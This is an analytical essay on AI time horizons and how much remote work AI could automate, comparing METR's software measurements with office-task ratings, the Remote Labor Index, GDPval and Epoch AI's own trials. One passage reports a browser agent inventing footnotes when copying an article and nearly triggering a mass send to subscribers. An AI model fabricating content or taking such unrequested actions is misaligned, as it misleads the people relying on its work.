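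The comparison with Newton is the weaker part of the argument, because people and AI can have different limits. Almost any healthy adult can remember what a month-long project is for, so this ability doesn't distinguish Newton from other people, but lacking it could still limit an AI. Defenders of METR's measure also reply that a steady trend can be useful for forecasting even if no theory explains it.

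That reply helps with predicting next year's score on METR's tasks, but it doesn't help much with the calculation here, which applies a horizon measured on software to thousands of other tasks and so needs an hour to mean roughly the same thing in each. Scholl's objection is therefore serious, and the best way to test it is to measure AI's success on other kinds of work.

### Office tasks rated by workers

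Mertens and colleagues have done this on by far the largest scale. They gave written assignments based on 6,648 O*NET tasks to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers who weren't told that AI had written the answers gave more than 60,000 ratings, scoring each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without changes, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

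Overall, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Success did fall with length, but only slightly. For scores of at least 7, the fitted line is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(*T*)

where *T* is the time a worker needs. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The unit of *T* has to be minutes. At the median task length of 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes, the line then gives 60%, which matches the overall average. If *T* were in hours, it would give 71%.

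The table compares this line with the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's software tasks.

| Human time | Good enough to use | Average worker's quality or better | Better than an average worker | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 58% | 33% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% | 47% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% | 5% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% | under 1% |

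Doubling the length of an office task lowers the share of AI answers that are good enough by only about two percentage points. Even on ten-minute tasks, about a third of answers were not good enough, so most failures on long tasks can't be due to length.

A curve this flat makes the time horizon almost meaningless. It crosses 50% success at about 100 hours, longer than nearly all the tasks in the study, and 80% at less than three seconds, far shorter than nearly all of them. The 100-hour figure would lead an employer to expect far too much of these models on short tasks, and the three-second figure would lead the same employer never to use them.

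The slope varies between kinds of work. Success fell by a statistically significant amount as tasks got longer in half of the 22 job families, and the study found no clear effect in the other half. The slope was steepest in personal care and service, at 0.39 for every tenfold increase in length, followed by architecture and engineering at 0.34. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, but AI did no worse on longer legal tasks than on shorter ones.

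Mertens and colleagues also found that newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers compare this broad improvement to a rising tide rather than a wave that suddenly makes long tasks possible. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length.

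They also calculate that the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is a shorter doubling time than METR's, but the curve is so flat that a small improvement in success rate is enough to double the length. The researchers prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

### Why the two curves differ

Part of the difference comes from how Mertens and colleagues chose their tasks. GPT-4 screened out tasks where a language model would save little time, and GPT-5 then checked that each assignment could be completed with text alone. This removed many tasks on which AI would fail completely, which probably raises the success rate at every length. It also makes the success rate fall less steeply with length if long tasks were removed more often than short ones.

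The form of the assignments probably matters more. Answers were limited to 700 words, so the AI wrote roughly as much for a 40-hour task as for a ten-minute one. A person who spends a week on a market analysis has to find the figures, ask colleagues what they mean, and notice days later that an early assumption was wrong. In the study, the AI received the facts and wrote a page or two, so it didn't have to do most of the work that requires coherence.

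Workers also judged the answers by reading them, whereas METR runs the program to see whether it works. A two-page plan for reorganising a warehouse can look fine to an experienced manager and still fail when carried out. Workers may miss more mistakes of this kind on long tasks, which would also flatten the curve.

Mertens and colleagues rule out some other explanations. METR's collection includes tasks of a few seconds that AI nearly always completes, but removing the shortest tasks hardly changes the slope of METR's curve. Errors in workers' time estimates would make any relationship look weaker, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Separate curves for each model are also mostly flat, so the result doesn't come from mixing strong and weak models.

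Workers did not rate AI much lower on long tasks than on short ones when the answer was only a page. We would expect much lower ratings if long tasks were harder mainly because they involve harder thinking, so this suggests that having to carry out the work over many steps is a large part of the difficulty for AI. The evidence is only moderate because raters may have missed mistakes. Researchers could settle the question by having AI carry out the same assignments in full, with real files and colleagues, and checking the results later.

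Until then, the horizon is a reasonable cutoff for tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones and the AI has to do the work itself. But applying the software curve to tasks that come with all the necessary information and end in a short document will rule out many that AI can already do about half the time.

### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 looks at work that people gave to Claude. In requests sent through its developer interface, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours. A straight line fitted to the results reached 50% at about three and a half hours. In ordinary chats, success fell more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

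We would expect this difference between the two if coherence matters. In a chat, the user reads each answer, points out mistakes and decides what to do next, so Claude doesn't have to keep a long task on track alone. Requests from software often have nobody doing this. The comparison is far from controlled, though, because people use the two services for different work and tend to choose tasks they expect Claude to manage. Claude also estimated how long each task would take a human and whether the task had succeeded.

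### Tasks that models think they could take over

Two Claude models rated O*NET's tasks for Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño. They classed 47.6% as tasks where an agent could do substantial parts but a person would still have to do or check something, and only 2.4% as tasks an agent could do entirely.

Tasks that take a person about 12 minutes were the most likely to be in that 2.4%. The odds fall for shorter and longer tasks, slowly at first. They are about 60% of their peak for a one-hour task and about a twelfth of it for an eight-hour task. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that many very short tasks are moments in physical or personal work, such as handing something to a patient, which an agent can't do separately. Long tasks usually combine several steps, and one step that needs a person rules out full delegation.

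These results are opinions about AI's abilities, and the models estimated the task lengths in the same answer. A task's apparent complexity alone may lead a model to give it a longer time and a lower rating. Even if the ratings are right, they don't show that coherence is the obstacle. For example, preparing company accounts may take a week and require an accountant's signature, which an AI couldn't provide even if it never lost track of anything.

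## Turning task lengths and AI limits into a share

The coherence-limited share depends on two things: how long remote tasks take people, and how long a task AI can complete. The first is best drawn as a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives, for any number of hours, the fraction of tasks that take a person no longer than that. If *F* is this curve and *H* is the AI's time horizon,

coherence-limited share = *F*(*H*)

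This is the same sum of task weights as before, but over thousands of tasks instead of four or five. The curve also shows that doubling the horizon can bring nearly a quarter of all remote tasks within AI's reach or almost none, depending on the starting horizon.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose task times are lognormal, the median task takes three hours, and 80% of tasks take eight hours or less. The 80% is the hackathon team's estimate, and the median is close to the 2.75 hours in the MIT survey. Then

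*F*(*H*) = Φ(ln(*H* ÷ 3) ÷ *σ*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and *σ* measures how widely task times vary. Since 80% of that curve lies below 0.84, *σ* must be ln(8 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.84, or about 1.17.

| Time horizon | Share of remote tasks that fit |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6% |
| 1 hour | 17% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 4 hours | 60% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 92% |
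| 40 hours | 99% |

Doubling the horizon from two hours to four adds more than 23 percentage points to the share, because so many tasks take between two and four hours. Doubling it from 40 hours to 80 adds only about one point, even though it could take an AI developer just as much effort.

The lognormal curve is least reliable for very long tasks. It implies that none of the roughly 6,400 remote tasks take more than six months, but the hackathon team found a handful that do. These tasks hardly affect a share that counts every task equally, but they matter much more if the share weights tasks by how long they take.

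### Weights and spread

If people do every task equally often, a 40-hour task takes up forty times as much of their year as a one-hour task. Weighting a lognormal distribution of task lengths by time multiplies its median by e^(*σ*²), about 3.9 in this example, and leaves its spread unchanged. Half of all working time then goes to tasks longer than about 12 hours.

| Assumption | 1-hour horizon | 8-hour horizon | 40-hour horizon |
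|---|---|---|---|
| Every task counts equally | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| Tasks count by time, all done equally often | 2% | 37% | 85% |
| Every task counts equally, with the MIT survey's wider spread | 28% | 73% | 94% |

People usually do long tasks less often, so the second row is probably too low. If they did a task half as often whenever it took twice as long, every task would take the same total time per year, and the share at eight hours would be 80% again. The true share is probably between 37% and 80%.

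The last row uses the MIT survey's median of 2.75 hours and its finding that a tenth of assignments took 25 hours or more. This wider spread of task lengths makes the share rise more slowly, so doubling the AI's time limit near the median adds about 16 percentage points instead of 23.

### How fast the share rises

A horizon that grows from one hour to 40 hours doubles 5.3 times, since 2^5.3 is about 40. The table shows how long that takes at four doubling times that METR measured or news outlets reported from its work.

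| Doubling time | From 17% to 80% of tasks | From 17% to 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 21 months | 37 months |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 13 months | 23 months |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 11 months | 19 months |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 9 months | 16 months |

Each of these trends is itself uncertain. For models since 2023, METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, so the full rise would take 19 to 28 months.

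An error in the measured horizon shifts the projected dates but not the speed of growth. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at eight hours could then really be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours, and the share anywhere from 55% to 94%. The same error would move the dates by eight months at the slowest of the four doubling times, and by less at the others.

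The hackathon team wrote that AI's automation potential could increase discontinuously. In this example the increase is steep but continuous. The share rises by at most about 3.4 points a month with a seven-month doubling time, and by at most 6.6 points with a 3.6-month doubling time. Someone who checked only once a year might still be shocked, because at the faster pace the share can go from 17% to 85% in twelve months.

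The share can rise in steps as new models are released. On METR's larger collection of tasks, the horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. In the example, that increase raises the share from 69% to 88%, although both horizon estimates have wide margins of error. A true jump in the share would require a very large number of tasks of almost exactly the same length, or a horizon that suddenly became much longer.

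The horizon might eventually grow faster than exponentially. One of METR's researchers thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case each doubling would at some point have to take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon would then go from one hour to 40 in 30 months, instead of the 37 it would take if every doubling took seven months. It would become infinite after 70 months.

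How quickly the doublings speed up matters less for the share than for other forecasts. The same researcher points out that the AI Futures Project's date for the first AI that can replace human programmers ranges from 2028 to 2050 depending on this speed-up. The share in the example reaches 99% before the speed-up has made much difference, so only the rare tasks that take months or years depend on it.

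### The hackathon team's projections

The hackathon team combined its task lengths with a seven-month doubling time and gave two very different figures for 2026. One was a share of nearly 20%, rising to close to 100% in 2030. The other was that AI would be coherent enough for more than 60% of tasks. The team also projected that fewer than 20% of tasks would remain out of reach by 2028.

The example makes it possible to work out which horizon each figure needs. A share of 60% needs a horizon of about four hours, and a share of nearly 20% needs one of just over an hour. METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, as quoted in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* With a doubling every seven months, they lead to these shares:

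| Date | 50% horizon | Share | 80% horizon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 hour | 17% | 15 minutes | 2% |
| Late April 2026 | 4 hours | 59% | 1 hour | 17% |
| Late January 2028 | 31 hours | 98% | 8 hours | 80% |

The figure of more than 60% fits the 50% horizon from about May 2026, and the team says it assumes a 50% success rate. By the end of the year, the horizon would be close to nine hours and the share would be 82%.

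The figure of nearly 20% is roughly the share of tasks for a one-hour horizon. AI reached that horizon at a 50% success rate in early 2025, so by that measure the figure is more than a year out of date for 2026. At an 80% success rate, the figure is about right for spring 2026, and the same series reaches 80% of tasks in early 2028 and nearly all of them by 2030. These results match all three of the team's lower figures.

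The most likely explanation is therefore that the two figures use different success rates, but the team doesn't say so, and starting the trend 14 months late would produce almost the same numbers. In either case, the lower series takes four years to rise from nearly 20% to nearly 100%, which is hard to call a discontinuity.

### How reliable the AI has to be

The required success rate matters just as much when the horizon is known. The next table starts from 50% horizons of 1, 8 and 40 hours and shows how many tasks fit if the AI has to succeed more often. Two columns use Ord's constant failure rate, which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. Another uses METR's shared slope, which makes it a fifth.

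| 50% horizon | Succeeds half the time | 80%, constant failure rate | 80%, METR's shared slope | 99%, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17% | 3% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 45% | 29% | 0.3% |
| 40 hours | 99% | 89% | 80% | 8% |

With an eight-hour horizon, an employer who accepts failure half the time could consider AI for four tasks in five. An employer who needs 80% success could consider it for fewer than half, and one who needs 99% for almost none. METR's co-author thinks some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or more. For those tasks, the eight-hour horizon shrinks to 14 minutes and the share to about 1%.

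Requiring a higher success rate delays the rise in the share without slowing it. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons (207 days). If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later. The delay is 16 months if horizons double every seven months, and eight months if they double every 3.6 months.

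The last row of the table is closest to METR's reading of November 2026. For self-contained work, a 50% horizon of about 40 hours becomes eight hours at 80% success, and the share is 80%. With a factor-of-two measurement error, the share could range from 60% to 92%. If the task lengths are based on how long experienced staff take, the 80% horizon is only about 25 minutes to an hour and a half, and the share falls to between 5% and 28%. The choice of whose working time to measure therefore affects the share more here than the likely error in the horizon does.

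### Replacing the cutoff with average success

A cutoff treats a task just under the horizon as within reach and a task just over it as out of reach, although AI is almost equally likely to succeed at both. An alternative is to count each task by the AI's probability of completing it. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *w* is the task's weight,

expected share = (sum of *w* × *p*(*t*)) ÷ (sum of *w*)

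With a constant failure rate, the expected shares for horizons of 1, 8 and 40 hours are about 23%, 70% and 91%, compared with 17%, 80% and 99% for the cutoff. The one-hour share is higher because AI sometimes completes tasks longer than its horizon, while the other two are lower because it fails at many shorter tasks. METR's logistic curve with the shared slope gives 31%, 67% and 87%, so the choice between these two curves makes little difference.

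The expected share is a better estimate of how much work AI would complete if it tried every task once, but it doesn't show how much work an employer could hand over to AI. With an expected share of 70%, AI would fail at three tasks in ten, and the employer would have to find out which ones.

The choice of curve matters a lot for written office tasks, where Mertens and colleagues found that success barely falls with length. With a 60% success cutoff, the best models' horizon grew from an hour and a half to about 65 hours between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and the share in the example rose from 28% to more than 99%. But average success on the same tasks rose only from about 58% to 68%.

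The cutoff makes modest progress look like AI taking over remote work because the curve is so flat. A cutoff at 80% success would instead understate progress. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the horizon at 80% never exceeded about five minutes during their study, which would put the share at about 0.1%.

In data from Mertens and colleagues, success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year at almost every task length. By contrast, the cutoff share in the worked example can rise by as much as 39 points in a year, even with a seven-month doubling time. If the flat curve is right for a type of work, AI will get better at long tasks gradually, with hardly any sudden jump. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 85% to 96% by 2030 for work as good as an average worker's, and nearly perfect results by about 2035. They think these dates are more likely to be too early than too late, because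 the growth in computing power behind recent progress may not last.

A careful estimate would therefore use the steep curve for tasks with many dependent steps and the flat curve for self-contained written tasks.

### Trying again

All of these shares assume that the AI gets one attempt at the whole task. If someone can recognise a good result cheaply, the AI can try several times. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models the reliability of AI agents, gives the standard formula for the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds:

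success in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At the horizon, where the chance of success on each try (*p*) is 50%, the chance of at least one success in four tries is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. To reach 80% in four tries, the AI needs a 33% chance on each. With an eight-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, it has that chance on tasks of nearly 13 hours. Four tries would raise the share of tasks it can do with 80% reliability from 45% to 89%, and many of the added tasks would be longer than the horizon.

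Real attempts are not independent, because they share the same model, the same instructions and, most importantly, the same task. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI on financial audits, includes eight attempts by each model at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on a single attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have passed 99% of tasks at least once in four tries, but it passed only 84% in four tries and 87% in eight. It passed 44% of tasks on all eight attempts and 13% on none, so retrying could help only with the remaining 43%.

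Some models gain more from a retry than others. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost the same success rate on one attempt, at 29% and 28%. Based on how often each model passed twice in a row, a second attempt would raise the success rate to about 41% for Kimi K3 but only about 34% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which mostly passed the same tasks each time.

METR's software tasks show the same pattern. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This limits how much retrying helps. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks and always failed on another third. If its chance on the remaining third was 50%, four tries would raise its overall success from 50% to 65%, compared with 94% if it had an independent 50% chance on every task. No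 number of tries would get it past 67%.

Retrying therefore raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. It helps most with tasks the AI completes only some of the time, and an employer can identify those by having the AI try each task in a sample several times.

### Splitting the task

Splitting a long task can help more. An AI with an eight-hour horizon and a constant failure rate has a 2^(−5), or about 3%, chance of completing a 40-hour task in one attempt. The table shows the effect of dividing the work into equal pieces, if someone checks each piece before the next one starts and lets the AI redo any that fail. It assumes that attempts are independent, so the last two columns are optimistic.

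| Pieces | One try each | Up to two tries each | Up to four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 40 hours | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 5 of 8 hours | 3% | 24% | 72% |
| 10 of 4 hours | 3% | 41% | 93% |
| 40 of 1 hour | 3% | 76% | over 99% |

In this model, dividing the work helps only because a failure can be caught early, so it wastes one hour of work instead of 40. The AI still has to get all 40 hours right. The checks also have to catch every mistake, because any that gets through will ruin the result.

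Splitting a task may also reduce mistakes, as it did when Zhao restarted a chain of calculations from the correct halfway answer. In practice, somebody must first verify the intermediate result.

The most extreme demonstration is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The leading reasoning models of 2025 could usually solve it with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but almost always failed with more. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves, or about 36 working weeks for a person making one move every five seconds.

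Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate AI agent, which saw only what it needed for that move. Several agents answered the same question, and the system accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other answer. It also threw out answers with warning signs such as the wrong format, since these often came with faulty reasoning. The system completed more than a million moves without an error, using fairly small models that don't reason before they answer.

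If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

An agent that is right 99% of the time makes its first mistake after about a hundred moves on average. The formula gives a 34% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves with a lead of three votes, and a 99% chance with a lead of four. Unlike retrying, voting doesn't require anyone to recognise a correct answer. But it works only if the AI is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, so it can't correct a step that the AI usually gets wrong in the same way.

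The puzzle is unusually easy to split into steps. Meyerson and colleagues knew the steps in advance, and they leave open how an AI system could find good steps on its own. The position of the disks also shows everything that matters about the previous moves. METR's typical long tasks are hard to split. When someone debugs a complex system, for example, each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An economics course is more like debugging than the puzzle.

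To allow for splitting, let *g* be the fraction of the work above the horizon that someone could divide into checkable pieces short enough for the AI. The share becomes

*F*(*H*) + *g* × (1 − *F*(*H*))

If *g* is one half, the share rises from 17% to 59% at a one-hour horizon, but only from 80% to 90% at an eight-hour one. The ceiling is therefore least reliable when horizons are short. Splitting also takes the most work at short horizons, since a 40-hour task needs at least 40 pieces at a one-hour horizon but only five at an eight-hour one.

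## Checking the projections against work done by December 2026

In 2025 the hackathon team projected that AI's time horizon would reach eight hours in 2026, and that lack of coherence would then no longer prevent AI from automating most remote tasks. By December 2026 the horizon had grown well past eight hours, but AI still failed at most of the remote projects researchers gave it, and employment had changed only modestly. These results suggest that AI lacked more than coherence, but they don't contradict the projection, which was conditional on coherence being the only thing AI lacked.

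### Horizons grew faster than the team assumed

If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have grown from one hour in February 2025 to eight hours in November 2026. METR's measurements passed eight hours about nine months earlier than that, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Faisal reports that the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours by November 2026. Going from one hour to 40 in 21 months means doubling about every four months.

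| Forecast or reading for late 2026 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling from early 2025 | about 9 hours |
| Cotra's forecast in January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| Cotra's forecast in March 2026 | over 100 hours |
| METR's reading in November 2026 | about 40 hours |

Cotra raised the forecast after seven weeks because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, from very precise specifications. The November measurement is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half the March guess. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the January median was too low by nearly three months of growth, and the March guess was too high by nearly five.

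Measurement error is unlikely to change the conclusion about the eight-hour projection. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and finds that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Applying both reductions in full would lower the November measurement from 40 hours to 13, which is still above eight.

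Cotra doubts the measure will mean much once horizons reach several weeks, because teams routinely divide projects of that length. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on software projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

### The Remote Labor Index

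The most direct test of whether automation followed is the *Remote Labor Index*, in which AI agents attempt 240 freelance projects that professionals have already completed. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover, and another is a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone.

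In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each result is decided by a majority vote of three evaluators, and the RLI reports 94.4% agreement among them. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait to see whether it succeeded.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, calculates that Manus would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers charged. Manus therefore automated 1.2% of the work by value.

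In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Part of the improvement came from a better setup. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, and many had only an hour. Claude Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out.

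These scores predate the best models of December 2026. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the top score would be about 37% by early December. This extrapolation is rough, but 37% is still far below the share of tasks that a 40-hour horizon would allow.

### Length does not explain which projects succeed

The projects are longer than typical O*NET tasks, so a fair comparison has to use their own lengths. The times freelancers reported have a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The Center for AI Safety says these times follow a lognormal distribution, so we can calculate how many projects fit within a given horizon. The table uses GPT-5's horizon for October 2025. For July 2026 it assumes 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably that spring. The 80% horizons are a fifth as long.

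| | Fit the 50% horizon | Fit the 80% horizon | Completed by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 19% | 2% | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 60% | 17% | 15.8% |

The 80% horizon gives almost exactly the right totals, but this seems to be a coincidence. If project length were what limited the AI, it would have completed mostly short projects. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a professional, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. The center concluded that time horizons do not fit this kind of work.

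Claude Fable 5 completed only about 38 projects, which may be too few to show a gentle decline in success as projects get longer, though a steep decline would probably be visible. With a 16-hour horizon, METR's shared-slope curve falls from 86% success on two-hour tasks to 27% on 50-hour tasks.

Longer projects in the Remote Labor Index aren't harder for the agent, even though it has to produce the finished files. This weakens one explanation for the flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found for office tasks, which is that the AI may have avoided most of the work that requires coherence because it only had to write a page or two.

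One reason may be that the hours this work takes a person are a poor guide to how many dependent steps it involves. Brand and Burnham suggest in the Epoch AI report *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that multimedia projects take people a long time because they contain many fiddly details. Modelling and animating a set of earbuds took a freelancer 60 hours. An AI can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet it can't transcribe music that a professional would transcribe quickly.

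The early agents' failures also point to other problems. In Scale AI's analysis, 45.6% of failed submissions were of unprofessional quality, 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for example showing a different house in each view. Some submissions had several faults. Inconsistency is the most likely sign of lost coherence. Incomplete work may be another, but a video can also be too short because the tool that made it produces only short clips.

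### Why GDPval gives a much higher score

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations with 30 tasks each. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the main score is the share of tasks on which they prefer the AI's work or rate the two as equal.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that the best model when OpenAI published GDPval in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Brand and Burnham compare GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

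| Test | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% |

The test with the shortest tasks doesn't have the highest score, partly because its designers revised tasks to make them harder for AI. A better comparison is one model on two tests. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. For a model with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, as Claude Opus 4.5 had at about that time, METR's shared-slope curve predicts 44% success on seven-hour tasks and 19% on 29-hour tasks. So task length might explain about 25 points of the nearly 70-point gap between GPT-5.2's scores.

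Differences in the type of work probably account for most of the rest. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing tasks, delivered as text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of design, video, audio and 3D modelling, and no back-end programming. AI models are much weaker at visual work than at text, so the index probably understates how much remote work AI can do, and GDPval probably overstates it.

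Windfall Trust offers another explanation, that GDPval's instructions are detailed while freelance briefs leave much unsaid. This is less convincing, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the job, and Brand and Burnham describe both tests as supplying everything necessary. The explanation may still be partly true, since a brief for an advertisement can leave more to taste than one for a price quotation.

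A perfect score on either test wouldn't mean AI could do the jobs. In both, the AI receives one set of instructions and hands in one set of files, without questions, feedback or a company's policies to consider. Brand and Burnham expect that as scores rise, people will spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking.

### Three reasons why short tasks stay with people

In 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI gave three reasons why people still did so many shorter tasks. Some of those reasons have held up better than others.

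The explanation it considered probably the most important is that a horizon applies only to the kind of work used to measure it. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically needed under two minutes. The best AI systems at the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time, even though their horizon on software tasks was an hour. The Remote Labor Index supports this explanation, since AI systems with a software horizon of 16 hours or more still fail at most of its projects.

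Epoch AI also gave reliability as an explanation, since many jobs need success rates of 95% or better. People fail too, but Epoch AI thought many human failures in METR's timings came from missing expertise, boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early. The reliability explanation is now much weaker for software. With a 40-hour horizon, the shared-slope curve gives a 96% chance of success on a one-hour task. The curve is not trustworthy for very short tasks, but reliability alone can no longer explain why people still do most hour-long programming tasks that tolerate an occasional failure.

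The remaining reason is that real tasks are connected to other tasks and depend on knowledge the AI doesn't have, as Epoch AI's email example illustrates. The AI would need memory and access to records to get that knowledge, because a longer horizon doesn't supply it.

### AI tries to do Epoch AI's work

An Epoch AI researcher tested this in February 2026 by giving AI three tasks from the group's own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the results, which were almost the opposite of what the tasks' lengths would predict.

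The longest task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The researcher guessed it would take a person several days. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and some features were missing.

In another task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about a forecasting survey from the survey's data. The draft left out some of the questions and gave unsupported explanations. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the draft had graphs and links but also new errors, and the researcher would rather have started from scratch.

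The shortest task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point it hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding the website by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for publishing it. The website forecast relied partly on METR's trend, which suggested a horizon of roughly a day by December. Horizons grew longer than that, but in the later trial that Hong reports, newer models still fell short on the staff's work.

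These are a few tasks at one organisation, chosen because they were likely to be hard, and the researcher spent at most an hour on each. They are weak evidence of how much remote work AI can do, but better evidence of why it fails, because someone who knew the work watched the failures. The footnotes went wrong because the agent couldn't operate a website, and the article went wrong partly because Claude didn't know what the researcher wanted.

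### Jobs, freelance contracts and use of AI

US payroll data show a limited effect on employment so far. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) finds only modest overall differences in employment between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of employment in its sample in November 2022, employment has done noticeably worse in the most exposed occupations. This pattern grew stronger in the nine months after researchers first described it. It is related to how much people use AI to automate work in an occupation, but not to how much they use it as an aid.

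Junior employees may get shorter and better-defined tasks than their senior colleagues. If so, the coherence argument would predict this pattern. But the pattern could also arise because junior employees know less about the organisation, because they have less say in decisions, or because employers can more easily hold off hiring them. Payroll records don't include task lengths, so we can't use them to distinguish between these explanations.

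Freelance work comes closer, because each contract has a price and often a number of hours. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

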